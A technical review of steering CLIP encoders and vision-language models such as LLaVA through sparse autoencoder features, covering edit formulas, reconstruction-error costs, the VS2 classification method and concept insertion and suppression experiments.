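# Steering vision encoders and vision-language models through sparse autoencoder features

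## Image encoders, sparse autoencoders and the idea of steering

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. Some systems compare those vectors with text to classify the picture. Vision-language models pass them to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as pencils, blond hair or a watery background. Steering through SAE features means increasing or removing one while the model runs and checking how the output changes. Much of its appeal is that it requires no retraining and no change to the prompt.

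### From pixels to tokens

Most of the encoders in this literature are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The model places one extra vector, the class (CLS) token, in front of them. This token starts out the same for every image and ends up representing the image as a whole.

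The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" size of the model and 24 in "Large". Each layer has two steps. Self-attention lets every token draw on every other token, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the vector z that came in:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Each token is a running sum, called the residual stream, that is passed from layer to layer. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that SAEs for image encoders are typically applied to this stream. Anything an edit adds to the stream at one layer stays in the sum and reaches later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

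*Sparse CLIP* also describes CLIP as arguably the default image encoder for multimodal language models. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into one shared space. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training increased the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and decreased it for all the mismatched combinations.

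CLIP can therefore classify images without any training on the classes. A user puts each candidate class name into a template ("A photo of a tabby cat"), encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's embedding. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of a thousand photo categories, this "zero-shot" procedure reached 76.2% accuracy. That matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

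In the transformer versions of CLIP, the image embedding comes from the CLS token alone. A steering edit to the patch tokens can therefore change the classification only if a later attention step carries it into the CLS token.

### What LLaVA receives

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, uses CLIP's patch tokens. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected these tokens to Vicuna, an open language model, through a single matrix that maps image vectors into the space of word embeddings. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together. CLIP stayed frozen throughout. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 90.92% with patch tokens taken from before CLIP's last layer and 89.96% with tokens taken from after it. They guessed that the last layer emphasizes global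 properties of the image over local detail.

The follow-up paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network (the projector) and uses a CLIP encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides each image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how the 576 CLIP vectors become 576 visual tokens, which join the embeddings of the prompt's words in one sequence. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has a 24-layer CLIP encoder that feeds a 32-layer Vicuna.

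CLIP's classifier uses the CLS token and LLaVA uses the patch tokens, so an SAE has to be trained on the kind of token it will edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP's interpretability with SAEs trained on CLS tokens, but steers LLaVA with an SAE trained on randomly chosen tokens. That SAE could be used in LLaVA directly because LLaVA's training left the encoder unchanged. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) works with Gemma 3, whose encoder also stays frozen, and InternVL3, whose encoder changed during joint training with the language model. An SAE trained on InternVL3's original encoder might fit the adapted one badly.

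### Why single neurons make poor handles

Steering an encoder by editing its own neurons (single coordinates of its activation vectors) instead of SAE features is difficult because single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Pach and colleagues describe one that responds to both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction spread across many neurons. On this account, each neuron takes part in many concepts. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for far more than 1,024 nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts occur in any one image.

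Pach and colleagues measured the problem by scoring each unit on how similar its activating images are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. In every CLIP layer they tried, the best raw neuron scored 0.01. The best unit of an SAE with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. The paper also reports perfect scores for much wider SAEs, but picking the best of 65,000 units rather than 1,024 gives them an unfair advantage, so the equal-width comparison is more reliable. Human raters answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused. Their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time, but only 55.7% of the time when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other.

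Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) applied a harsher test to DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a unit together cover a category in the WordNet hierarchy, such as whales or woodwind instruments. None of the 61,440 original dimensions came close to covering one, while 479 of the 491,520 SAE features did, compared with six of the same number of random vectors. The SAE features did clearly better, but only about one in a thousand passed, which is a reason not to think of the dictionary as a tidy list of categories.

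### The sparse autoencoder

Let x be the activation vector of one token at one layer. The SAE's encoder computes a long list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f(x) + b = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

W and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column j of D, written dⱼ, is the decoder direction of feature j, which is the vector the feature adds when it is active. The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the reconstruction error is e(x) = x − x̂.

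Training must make x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero. The classic recipe minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where the second term, the L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the activations, and λ sets the price. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. This fixes the sparsity directly. In a Matryoshka SAE the features form nested groups, and the smaller groups must reconstruct the vector without help from the rest. Training can also leave dead features, which almost never activate and so waste their place in the dictionary; gradual introduction of the penalty and extra loss terms reduce their number.

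SAEs vary widely in size. Ferrando and colleagues used 8,192 features, while Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, expanded CLIP's 768 dimensions to 49,152. Their L1-trained SAEs were also much less sparse than comparable SAEs on the language model GPT-2. A patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features at once, compared with 20 to 50 for a GPT-2 token. One feature is therefore a small part of the SAE's representation of a patch, and removing it leaves hundreds of others in place.

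### How a feature gets its name

Training yields numbered features without labels. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. In one of Pach and colleagues' dictionaries, for example, feature 39 is the "pencil" feature because its top images show pencils. This works for a few dozen features. For thousands, researchers show the top images (five per feature in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments) to a vision-language model and ask what they have in common.

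Labelling features takes less work in CLIP, because its text encoder puts words in the same space as images. Joseph and colleagues encoded a list of 5,000 words, raised the activation of one feature at a time, and recorded which words became more probable as descriptions of the image. A label obtained this way already reflects an effect of the feature. But if the list has no word for what a feature represents, the feature will get a poor label or a vague spread of labels.

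One source of error in naming features from their top-activating images is that some things often appear together in photographs. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, the top images for one feature led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", whereas steering the feature produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. They also examined the 300 features on which the two naming methods differed most in one measure of quality. For InternVL3, names based on top images with a heatmap overlay mislabelled a background feature as an animal in 125 cases, compared with 19 when the inactive patches were covered up instead. Because these features were chosen for disagreement, the counts don't give error rates for the whole dictionary, but the gap suggests that much of the error comes from how the images are presented to the model doing the naming.

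Masking does not help when a feature activates on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image, which can happen because attention mixes information across the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the parts of the input that caused them. Their "Despair" feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills together with a frowning face caused the activation. They judged about 14% of the first 100 features at layer 22 of a CLIP encoder to be displaced in this way, and found few before layer 9. They made these judgments manually and acknowledge that they are subjective. Still, the finding is relevant to steering because Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA at layer 22.

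Two features can even activate on the same images, in the same locations, and differ in meaning. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show a pair in which one feature tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They also tested how well written descriptions predict when features activate. A language model (GPT-5.6-Terra) described each feature from its top images, then was given two new, similar images and had to pick the one that activated the feature more. Its accuracy was 71 to 74% on ImageNet, but only 59 to 63% on datasets of bird species and car models, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images that do not activate the feature improved accuracy a lot, and adding reconstructions of what an image looks like with the feature turned up or down improved it a little more in seven of eight settings.

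Even a perfect name of this kind would describe only when a feature activates, which the encoder matrix W determines. An edit changes the token along the decoder direction dⱼ, and whatever reads the token afterwards may respond in a way the name doesn't suggest, or hardly at all. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) therefore treat SAE features as hypotheses about the model that only an intervention can test.

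### Steering, and where the edit goes

To steer a model, a researcher changes a feature's activation while the model processes an image, leaves all weights unchanged, and lets the rest of the computation run. The researcher can set the activation to a chosen value (clamping), set it to zero (zero ablation), or add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction without first reading the activation (additive steering).

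An edit inside the image encoder changes the visual tokens that the language model receives, which are its only access to the image. The depth of the edit also matters. Pach and colleagues edit the tokens at the point where LLaVA takes them from the encoder, so the altered vectors go directly to the projector. Ferrando and colleagues mostly edit halfway up the encoder, so the remaining layers transform the edit before it leaves the encoder.

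Editing the language model is a different kind of experiment from editing the vision encoder, even when papers describe both in the same terms, because the language model processes the image together with the question and the partly written answer. In exploratory work on LLaVA's language model, Olson and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in pictures and in text. *Dr. No* (2026) steers features associated with abstaining or committing to an answer, to control whether a vision-language model answers a question when the image does not support an answer. Editing CLIP could not target that decision directly, since in LLaVA the encoder never receives the question.

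Where an edit is made affects how to interpret its result. If a vision-language model stops mentioning a knife after an edit to its language model, the edit may have suppressed the word and left the visual information intact. That explanation is much less plausible after an edit to the image encoder, though some of the hundreds of other active features may still encode some information about the knife.

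Wherever the edit is made, a study must first establish that it changed the target, which does not always happen. When Gu and colleagues scaled single patch features, the monitored feature moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time. CLS features, which they steered through combinations of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. They attribute the shortfall to limits of both the SAE and the decoder that turned edited vectors back into images.

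A study also needs to measure the damage an edit does, such as the shift in unrelated features or the accuracy on images where the edit should make no difference. If a steered model answers "pencil" to every question, it has moved towards the target but become useless.

The last question is whether a random or simpler edit would have had the same effect, since any large enough edit will disturb a network. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their test with random vectors of equal length and with shuffled features, which did much worse. Joseph and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones and with CLIP's own neurons. A more demanding test is to compare SAE features with simpler methods that need no SAE: steering along a dense direction, such as the difference between the average activations of two groups of images, or adding a sentence to the prompt. Where either works equally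 well, training an autoencoder needs a justification other than control.

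## How an edit is computed and what the autoencoder itself costs

Algebra partly answers whether an SAE edit differs from steering along an ordinary direction. For a token with activation x, let aₖ be the value that the SAE's encoder gives feature k. Papers use at least three formulas for raising a feature, and one of them changes much more than that feature.

### Three formulas for raising a feature

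The most direct way to clamp feature k to a value α is to overwrite aₖ and decode the new list of feature values. A single term of the decoder's sum changes:

x′ = x̂ + (α − aₖ)dₖ

Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA by clamping through the reconstruction. The language model receives a decoded vector in place of each original one, without whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, even on tokens where α equals aₖ. For an SAE on CLIP's CLS tokens with 20 active features, the sparsity they chose, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variance. Allowing 50 active features raised this to 74.9% but made the features less focused. The figure for patch tokens may differ, but a loss of this order is too large to ignore. Comparing steered LLaVA with ordinary LLaVA therefore mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. A cleaner control is LLaVA with the SAE inserted and no feature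 altered.

It is easy to avoid the loss. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, an earlier version of their paper on testable features, compute the error e(x) = x − x̂ before the edit and add it back afterwards. The reconstruction then cancels out:

x′ = x̂ + (α − aₖ)dₖ + e(x) = x + (α − aₖ)dₖ

If α equals aₖ, the token is unchanged. Gu and colleagues use the same formula but multiply the feature by a factor γ, so that α = γaₖ and the token moves by (γ − 1)aₖdₖ. They keep the original token because SAE errors in all dimensions would otherwise blur the change they want to see. On a patch where the feature is inactive, aₖ and all its multiples are zero, so multiplying can strengthen a concept that is already there but, unlike clamping, can't introduce a new one.

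Additive steering leaves aₖ out:

x′ = x + αdₖ

Additive steering needs only one column of the decoder matrix, so no SAE has to run alongside the model. This can save a lot of computation. The SAE that Pach and colleagues insert into LLaVA has 65,536 features for 1,024-dimensional tokens, or about 134 million weights, and it processes every patch token of every image. The drawback of additive steering is that it pushes every token equally far, so a patch that already shows the concept ends up further along the feature's direction than one that doesn't. Where the feature is inactive, additive steering and error-keeping clamping give the same result.

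A small example makes the differences visible. Let x = (2, 1, 0.5), and suppose the SAE has two features, one along each of the first two axes, with values 1.8 and 0.9 and no offset. The reconstruction is then (1.8, 0.9, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Setting the second feature to 5 gives:

| Edit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping through the reconstruction | x̂ + (5 − 0.9)d₂ | (1.8, 5, 0) |
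| Clamping that keeps the error | x + (5 − 0.9)d₂ | (2, 5.1, 0.5) |
| Additive steering | x + 5d₂ | (2, 6, 0.5) |

Clamping through the reconstruction removes the third coordinate because the SAE has no feature for it. If that coordinate encoded that the picture was taken at night, the edit removes that information too. The other two edits change only the second coordinate, and they differ only by the 0.9 that was already there.

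Joseph and colleagues do not say in the main text whether their edits keep the reconstruction error, so some of the changes they measure could come from the reconstruction.

### A direction found without labels

Both edits that keep the error have the form x + c·dₖ, with c = α − aₖ or c = α. This is ordinary steering along a direction, and the same formula works with a dense direction, such as the difference between two groups' averages. The SAE provides the vector dₖ and, for clamping, the activation aₖ, which measures how much of that direction the token already contains. Because training finds dₖ without labels, nobody has to sort images beforehand, but someone still has to work out what the direction means.

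Clamping feature k to α doesn't guarantee that the feature will equal α if the SAE encodes the edited token again, because the encoder's weights for a feature and its decoder direction are separate vectors. The edit can also shift other features. Before the ReLU, feature j changes by (α − aₖ) times the dot product of its encoder weights and dₖ. No other feature changes in the example because the axes are perpendicular, but a real dictionary has far more features than the space has dimensions, so its directions can't all be perpendicular.

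The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations and the length of the decoder directions. Pach and colleagues use 100 in one of their tests, and Joseph and colleagues use 150 with decoder directions of length one. Stevens and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before training, and on that scale 100 would be enormous. Later layers normalise each token before using it, so as α grows, the token points more nearly along dₖ and the image contributes less. This probably explains why Joseph and colleagues saw no further change above 150. An edit at that strength shows the effect of dₖ almost in isolation, so it is weak evidence of the direction's role in an ordinary picture.

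### Removing a feature and going below zero

Zero ablation is the case α = 0. It gives x − aₖdₖ if the reconstruction error is kept, and x̂ − aₖdₖ if the edit goes through the reconstruction. In additive steering, α = 0 means no edit, and removing the feature would require computing aₖ first. Ablating a set of features, as Joseph and colleagues do, means subtracting the sum of their contributions.

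Keeping the error can leave part of an ablated concept in the activation. Ablating the second feature in the example gives (2, 0.1, 0.5) with the error and (1.8, 0, 0) without it. The leftover 0.1 is a trace of the concept that the SAE didn't capture, and later layers may still use it. Clamping through the reconstruction removes such traces along with the rest of the error. So if an ablation that keeps the error doesn't change the output, the model may be relying on the part of the concept that the feature didn't capture.

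Some researchers set α below zero, a value the ReLU never produces in training. With α = −5 the example becomes (2, −4.9, 0.5), which does more than remove the concept because the token now points away from it. Pach and colleagues use negative values to stop LLaVA mentioning knives or a laptop, and they apply them to every token, including those where the feature was inactive. If the knife disappears from the description only at a strongly negative value, the experiment shows that the direction can suppress the word, but not that the feature's normal activity made LLaVA mention the knife. Gu and colleagues also allow negative factors, but they multiply the feature's value, so their edit reverses the feature only where it was active.

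### All patches, some patches or the CLS token

An image produces hundreds of tokens, so researchers must choose which ones to apply the formula to. Both Pach et al. and Joseph et al. set the feature to the same value on every patch. This is a strong intervention when adding a concept, because it applies equally to patches of sky, table and background.

Removing a feature is gentler because it changes only the patches where the feature is active. Stevens and colleagues trained a classifier on DINOv2 that assigns a category to each patch, then suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches of a picture just before the encoder's final layer. The former sand patches became "earth, ground" and "water", and the rest hardly changed. Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that the features act almost independently. Part of the result follows from the formula, though. If they suppressed the feature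 by setting it to zero, every patch without sand kept its original vector exactly, and only attention in the one remaining layer could have altered its category. The change in the sand patches is therefore more informative than the lack of change elsewhere.

Their interactive tool also lets a user pick individual patches and raise or lower features there. Gu and colleagues instead automatically rank the patches by the feature's activation and edit the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. This protects regions that have little to do with the feature, but the edit will miss any patch where the model stores the same information in another form.

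Editing the CLS token is the most direct way to change CLIP's classification, but it has no effect in LLaVA or on the images that Gu and colleagues decode, because both depend only on patch tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore control CLS features indirectly, through the patches. For each patch, they compute the gradient of the CLS feature's value, which is the direction in which a small change to the patch raises the feature fastest. They score patch features by their activation and by how strongly their decoder directions align with the gradient, and keep the highest-scoring ones. They then sum those decoder directions, weighted by alignment, and move the patches along the result.

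This is additive steering again, with a blend of directions that differs from patch to patch. The blend gives smoother control than a single patch feature. The correlation between edit strength and response was 0.93 for CLS features and 0.71 for single patch features. In one example, the effect stopped growing once the blend contained about 128 patch features, so a concept that one CLS feature represents can depend on many local concepts.

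### Amplifying every active feature

*Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2026) amplifies every feature the SAE finds in an image, rather than a chosen one, to make CLIP a better classifier. The method trains a top-k SAE on the CLS tokens of a dataset's unlabelled training images. At test time, it multiplies all active features by γ, decodes them, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. It then multiplies the difference by λ, adds it to the original final-layer CLS token, and rescales the result to that token's original length. A variant, VS2++, uses similar images to decide which features to favour.

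Where this edit leads follows from the definitions. The features' joint contribution is the reconstruction minus the SAE's offset b, so multiplying them all by γ changes the reconstruction by (γ − 1)(x̂ − b). With β = λ(γ − 1), and before the rescaling,

x′ = x + β(x̂ − b)

and since x̂ = x − e(x),

x′ = x + β(x − b) − βe(x)

The term β(x − b) pushes the embedding directly away from the SAE's learned centre b, whichever features are active. The dictionary affects the edit only through the residual in the last term. If b lies near the average embedding, the ratio of the residual's squared length to that of the push is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's squared error divided by the embedding's squared distance from the mean. For the SAEs on ViT-B/32, the smaller of two CLIP encoders, FVU was 0.28 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), 0.25 on CUB-200 (200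 bird species) and 0.51 on Tiny-ImageNet. The residual was therefore roughly half as long as the push on the first two datasets and 0.7 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

In the earlier example, b is zero. Setting β = 1 gives (3.8, 1.9, 0.5), and rescaling to the original length gives about (2.04, 1.02, 0.27). Amplifying the features here mostly shrinks the third coordinate, which the SAE can't represent. It falls by almost half, while the first two barely change.

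With a perfect SAE, even this effect would vanish. CLIP's choice of class depends only on the direction of the embedding, and x + β(x − b) has the same direction as x − (β/(1 + β))b. Chatzoudis and colleagues found the highest CIFAR-100 accuracy at λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, where β is 1.05. At that setting, a perfect SAE would subtract about half of one fixed vector from every embedding, which can be done without any SAE features. None of the baselines in their main table subtracts such a vector, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from moving away from the centre and how much from what the SAE leaves out.

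Their appendix gives some reason to doubt that the benefit comes from particular concepts, because very different steering vectors improved accuracy by practically the same amount. They tried 13 SAEs that differed up to fourfold in width and eightfold in the number of active features, and accuracy stayed between 64.10% and 64.61%. Yet the average cosine similarity between steering vectors from different SAEs was as low as 0.14. Under the formula, this can happen only if the learned centres or the errors differ considerably.

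In this formula, λ and γ affect the result only through λ(γ − 1), so VS2 has one strength setting to tune rather than two. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the best settings as those where λγ lies between about 2 and 3, but that product does not determine the strength of the edit. With λ = 2 and γ = 1, for instance, the product is 2 and the edit does nothing.

### What reconstruction alone costs

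The same experiments give the clearest measurement of the price of replacing an activation with its reconstruction. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32, in per cent, with no labelled examples:

| What happens to the CLS token | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary CLIP) | 61.07 | 51.76 | 56.64 |
| Reconstruction in the final layer | 58.22 | 48.08 | 36.33 |
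| Reconstruction in every layer | 58.01 | 47.45 | 30.56 |
| Final-layer reconstruction, features × 1.5 | 62.69 | 49.41 | 39.49 |
| VS2 (original plus the change) | 64.52 | 52.69 | 58.14 |

Passing the final token through the SAE, with no feature altered, lowers the score by 2.85 points on CIFAR-100 and 20.31 on Tiny-ImageNet. Keeping the original token and adding only the change from steering raises the score by 3.45 and 1.50 points, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, the choice between these two formulas therefore affects the score far more than the steering does.

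How much accuracy is lost to reconstruction depends on the autoencoder. For ViT-B/16, a CLIP encoder with smaller patches, Chatzoudis and colleagues used SAEs with 256 active features instead of 64, and FVU fell to 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.30 on Tiny-ImageNet. Final-layer reconstruction then lowered accuracy by 0.54 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.24 on Tiny-ImageNet, while VS2 gained 4.12 and 1.84 points. But FVU alone doesn't predict the loss. The ViT-B/32 SAE had a lower FVU on CUB-200 than on CIFAR-100, yet it lowered accuracy more on CUB-200, by 3.68 points. Bird species often differ in small markings, which may contribute little to squared error but matter a lot for classification.

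Multiplying the features by 1.5 before decoding recovers 4.47 of the points on CIFAR-100, enough to overtake ordinary CLIP. This is surprising because scaling every feature equally adds no information about which features matter. The result points in the same direction as the original reconstruction minus a third of b, so on CIFAR-100 moving away from the centre helps even without the original embedding. On Tiny-ImageNet the same step recovers only 3.16 points, and accuracy returns to CLIP's level only when the sum again includes the original embedding, with its reconstruction error.

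Another of their tests suggests that the reconstruction error contains information about the image. They set the active features to zero, and accuracy fell to 1.71% on CIFAR-100 and 16.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. They read the drop as proof that the features are essential for classification. But if the edit had replaced every embedding with the same vector, CLIP would have given every image the same answer and scored 1% and 0.5%. Some information about the images must therefore have survived, presumably in the reconstruction error, and more of it survived on Tiny-ImageNet, where the SAE reconstructs less well. Reversing the features' signs lowered accuracy to 0.06% on CIFAR-100 and 0.82% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 result is far below chance, as expected from an edit that pushes embeddings away from the right answer.

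VS2 also brought modest gains on the larger ViT-L/14, of 1.64 points on CIFAR-100, 1.76 on CUB-200 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet. Some individual classes changed by much more than the average. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on CIFAR-100's tractors rose from 55% to 80%, while some other classes lost accuracy by smaller amounts. Steering more layers reduced accuracy. With ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, steering only the last layer gave 68.08%, the last two 65.72% and the last three 59.36%, compared with 63.96% for ordinary CLIP. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the disturbances build up from layer to layer.

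The SAE here processes one token at one layer, which adds less than 0.1% to the image encoder's computation. That figure doesn't apply to SAEs that process every patch.

### When the autoencoder does not fit the images

The results so far used a separate SAE for each dataset. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained one ViT-B/32 SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together. With this shared SAE, VS2 still helped on CIFAR-100 (64.63%, FVU 0.22) and did better on Tiny-ImageNet than with that dataset's own SAE (59.73%, FVU 0.45). On CUB-200 it lowered accuracy from 51.76% to 48.81%, with an FVU of 1.93. An FVU above 1 means that the reconstruction is a worse estimate than the dataset's average embedding. In the VS2 formula, the residual is then longer than the push away from the centre, by a factor of about 1.4 if b is close to the average.

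They turned this into a safety check. If an image's FVU exceeds a threshold, the method skips steering and keeps CLIP's original embedding. Setting the threshold takes no labels, since it is a chosen quantile of the FVU values on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. They then tried the shared SAE on six datasets it had never seen, with these accuracies in per cent (the gate uses the 99% quantile):

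| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP | VS2, dataset's own SAE | VS2, shared SAE | Shared SAE with gate | Images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 27.69 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.09% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 54.80 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 6.97% |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.20 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.89% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 80.95 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.82% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.81 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.72% |
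| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 34.65 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.52% |

On Aircraft and SUN, the gate prevents losses of about six points by turning steering off for nearly every image. It also turns off steering that would have helped, losing the small gain on Food101 and most of the gain on Caltech101. Flower102 is the only dataset where steering selected images clearly beat steering all or none of them.

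Gating by reconstruction error failed on EuroSAT, where low error was evidently no sign that steering would help. With a stricter threshold, the 90% quantile, the gate steered the 54% of images that the SAE reconstructed best, and accuracy fell to 30.39%, below both ordinary CLIP and steering every image. The gate leaves the other images unchanged, so the whole loss relative to ordinary CLIP must come from the well-reconstructed ones. Loosening the threshold to the 99.5% quantile raised accuracy to 31.65%, with 92% of images steered.

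Some of the gated figures on the familiar datasets also can't be right as printed. At the 90% quantile on CIFAR-100, the gate leaves only 7 of the 10,000 test images (0.07%) unsteered, yet accuracy differs from ungated steering by 36 images (0.36 points). The large effects on Aircraft and SUN don't depend on discrepancies this small, but differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

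A further experiment shows that steering can improve classification accuracy more even when the SAE's reconstruction gets worse. Chatzoudis and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training that pulls each image's feature values towards the average for its class, which requires labels. Raising the term's weight from 0.1 to 2 worsened FVU on CIFAR-100 from 0.34 to 0.57 but increased accuracy from 68.80% to 70.76%.

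Retraining worked better than gating when unlabelled images from the new domain were available. An SAE trained on the dataset improved on ordinary CLIP in all six cases, by 0.48 points on Food101 and up to 3.04 on EuroSAT. Training the SAE on stored CLS embeddings takes about 14 million operations per image, compared with roughly 26 billion for fine-tuning the encoder.

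## Adding a concept to a blank image

The first demonstrations of steering with CLIP features, in 2024, used image generators. Some generators draw a picture from a CLIP embedding, so a researcher could raise one SAE feature in the embedding and look at what appeared in the picture. A similar check works with a vision-language model, which responds in text. The researcher gives the model a plain white image, adds a feature inside the image encoder, and asks what the image shows. If the model answers "a pencil", the pencil must have come from the edit, unless the model also tends to mention pencils when shown a blank image without the edit.

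A positive result shows that the feature is sufficient to evoke the concept in a blank image, but on a cluttered photograph the same edit would have to compete with other objects. Researchers also usually choose an edit strength that gives clear answers, which may be well above the values the feature takes on real images. The test cannot show that the model needs the feature to recognise a pencil, because a dictionary may contain several features that each evoke pencils, and the model might do without any one of them.

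### The pencil poem and the vanishing knives

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on two random tokens per ImageNet training image, taken from layer 22 of CLIP. They inserted the SAE after the image encoder of an otherwise unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B and clamped one feature to the same value on every token.

Pach and colleagues' main example is feature 39, the "pencil" feature. They gave LLaVA a white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". Without steering, LLaVA wrote a love poem that mentioned the colour white. As they raised the feature, attributes of pencils appeared in the poem, even though the instruction doesn't mention the image. At the highest values, the poem was only about pencils, so LLaVA was no longer writing the love poem it had been asked for. In the appendix to an earlier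 version of the paper, they repeated the experiment with a request for scientific article titles and features for polka dots, a shipwreck and a rainbow, with similar results.

Suppression is tested on real photographs because the image must already contain the concept. Pach and colleagues used one photo of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, and another of a laptop next to a holder full of pencils. Without steering, LLaVA described all of these objects. When they clamped the knife and laptop features to increasingly negative values, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and the laptop a computer monitor. At still lower values it stopped mentioning them, but still described the wooden board, the strawberries and the pencil holder.

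At the middle strengths, where LLaVA gave wrong names, the tokens probably still contained enough about each object's shape and surroundings for LLaVA to report something else in its place. Pach and colleagues suggest that suppression could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. A filter set too weakly would turn a correct description into a false one, which may be worse than no filter. Two photographs are also too few to show much about how reliable suppression is, and later studies tested this on object-removal benchmarks.

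### A hundred features instead of one

The published version of the paper adds a test with 100 features. To insert a concept, Pach and colleagues boosted a feature and gave LLaVA ten requests, such as "Invent a new holiday". A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the concept appeared in the answer and whether the answer still did what the request asked. To suppress a concept, they used a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe images. The judge then checked whether the concept had gone and whether LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly. They ran the same tests with a dense direction, the difference in means (DiffMean). The table shows how often, in per cent, each method met each criterion:

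| Criterion | SAE feature | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: the concept appeared | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Insertion: the answer followed the request | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Insertion: both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Suppression: the concept was gone | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Suppression: unrelated images described correctly | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Suppression: both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The pencil poem is a better result than most. Across the 100 features, fewer than half of the answers contained the concept, and only 42.4% both contained it and followed the request.

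SAE features did better than DiffMean mainly because they did less damage. DiffMean inserted the concept slightly more often, but weaker steering might have reduced both its damage and its insertions. Because each method was tested at only one strength, the results can't show whether SAE features provide a better direction or just a weaker edit. A fairer comparison would plot success against damage over a range of strengths. The suppression result is harder to explain by a difference in strength, because the two methods removed the concept at almost the same rate, yet DiffMean spoiled far more descriptions of unrelated images.

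The table has no row for unsteered LLaVA, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret. LLaVA may have omitted the concept from some descriptions even without suppression, and those cases would count as successes. It may also describe some unrelated images incorrectly without the edit, so the edit may not have caused all of the 18.6% that went wrong.

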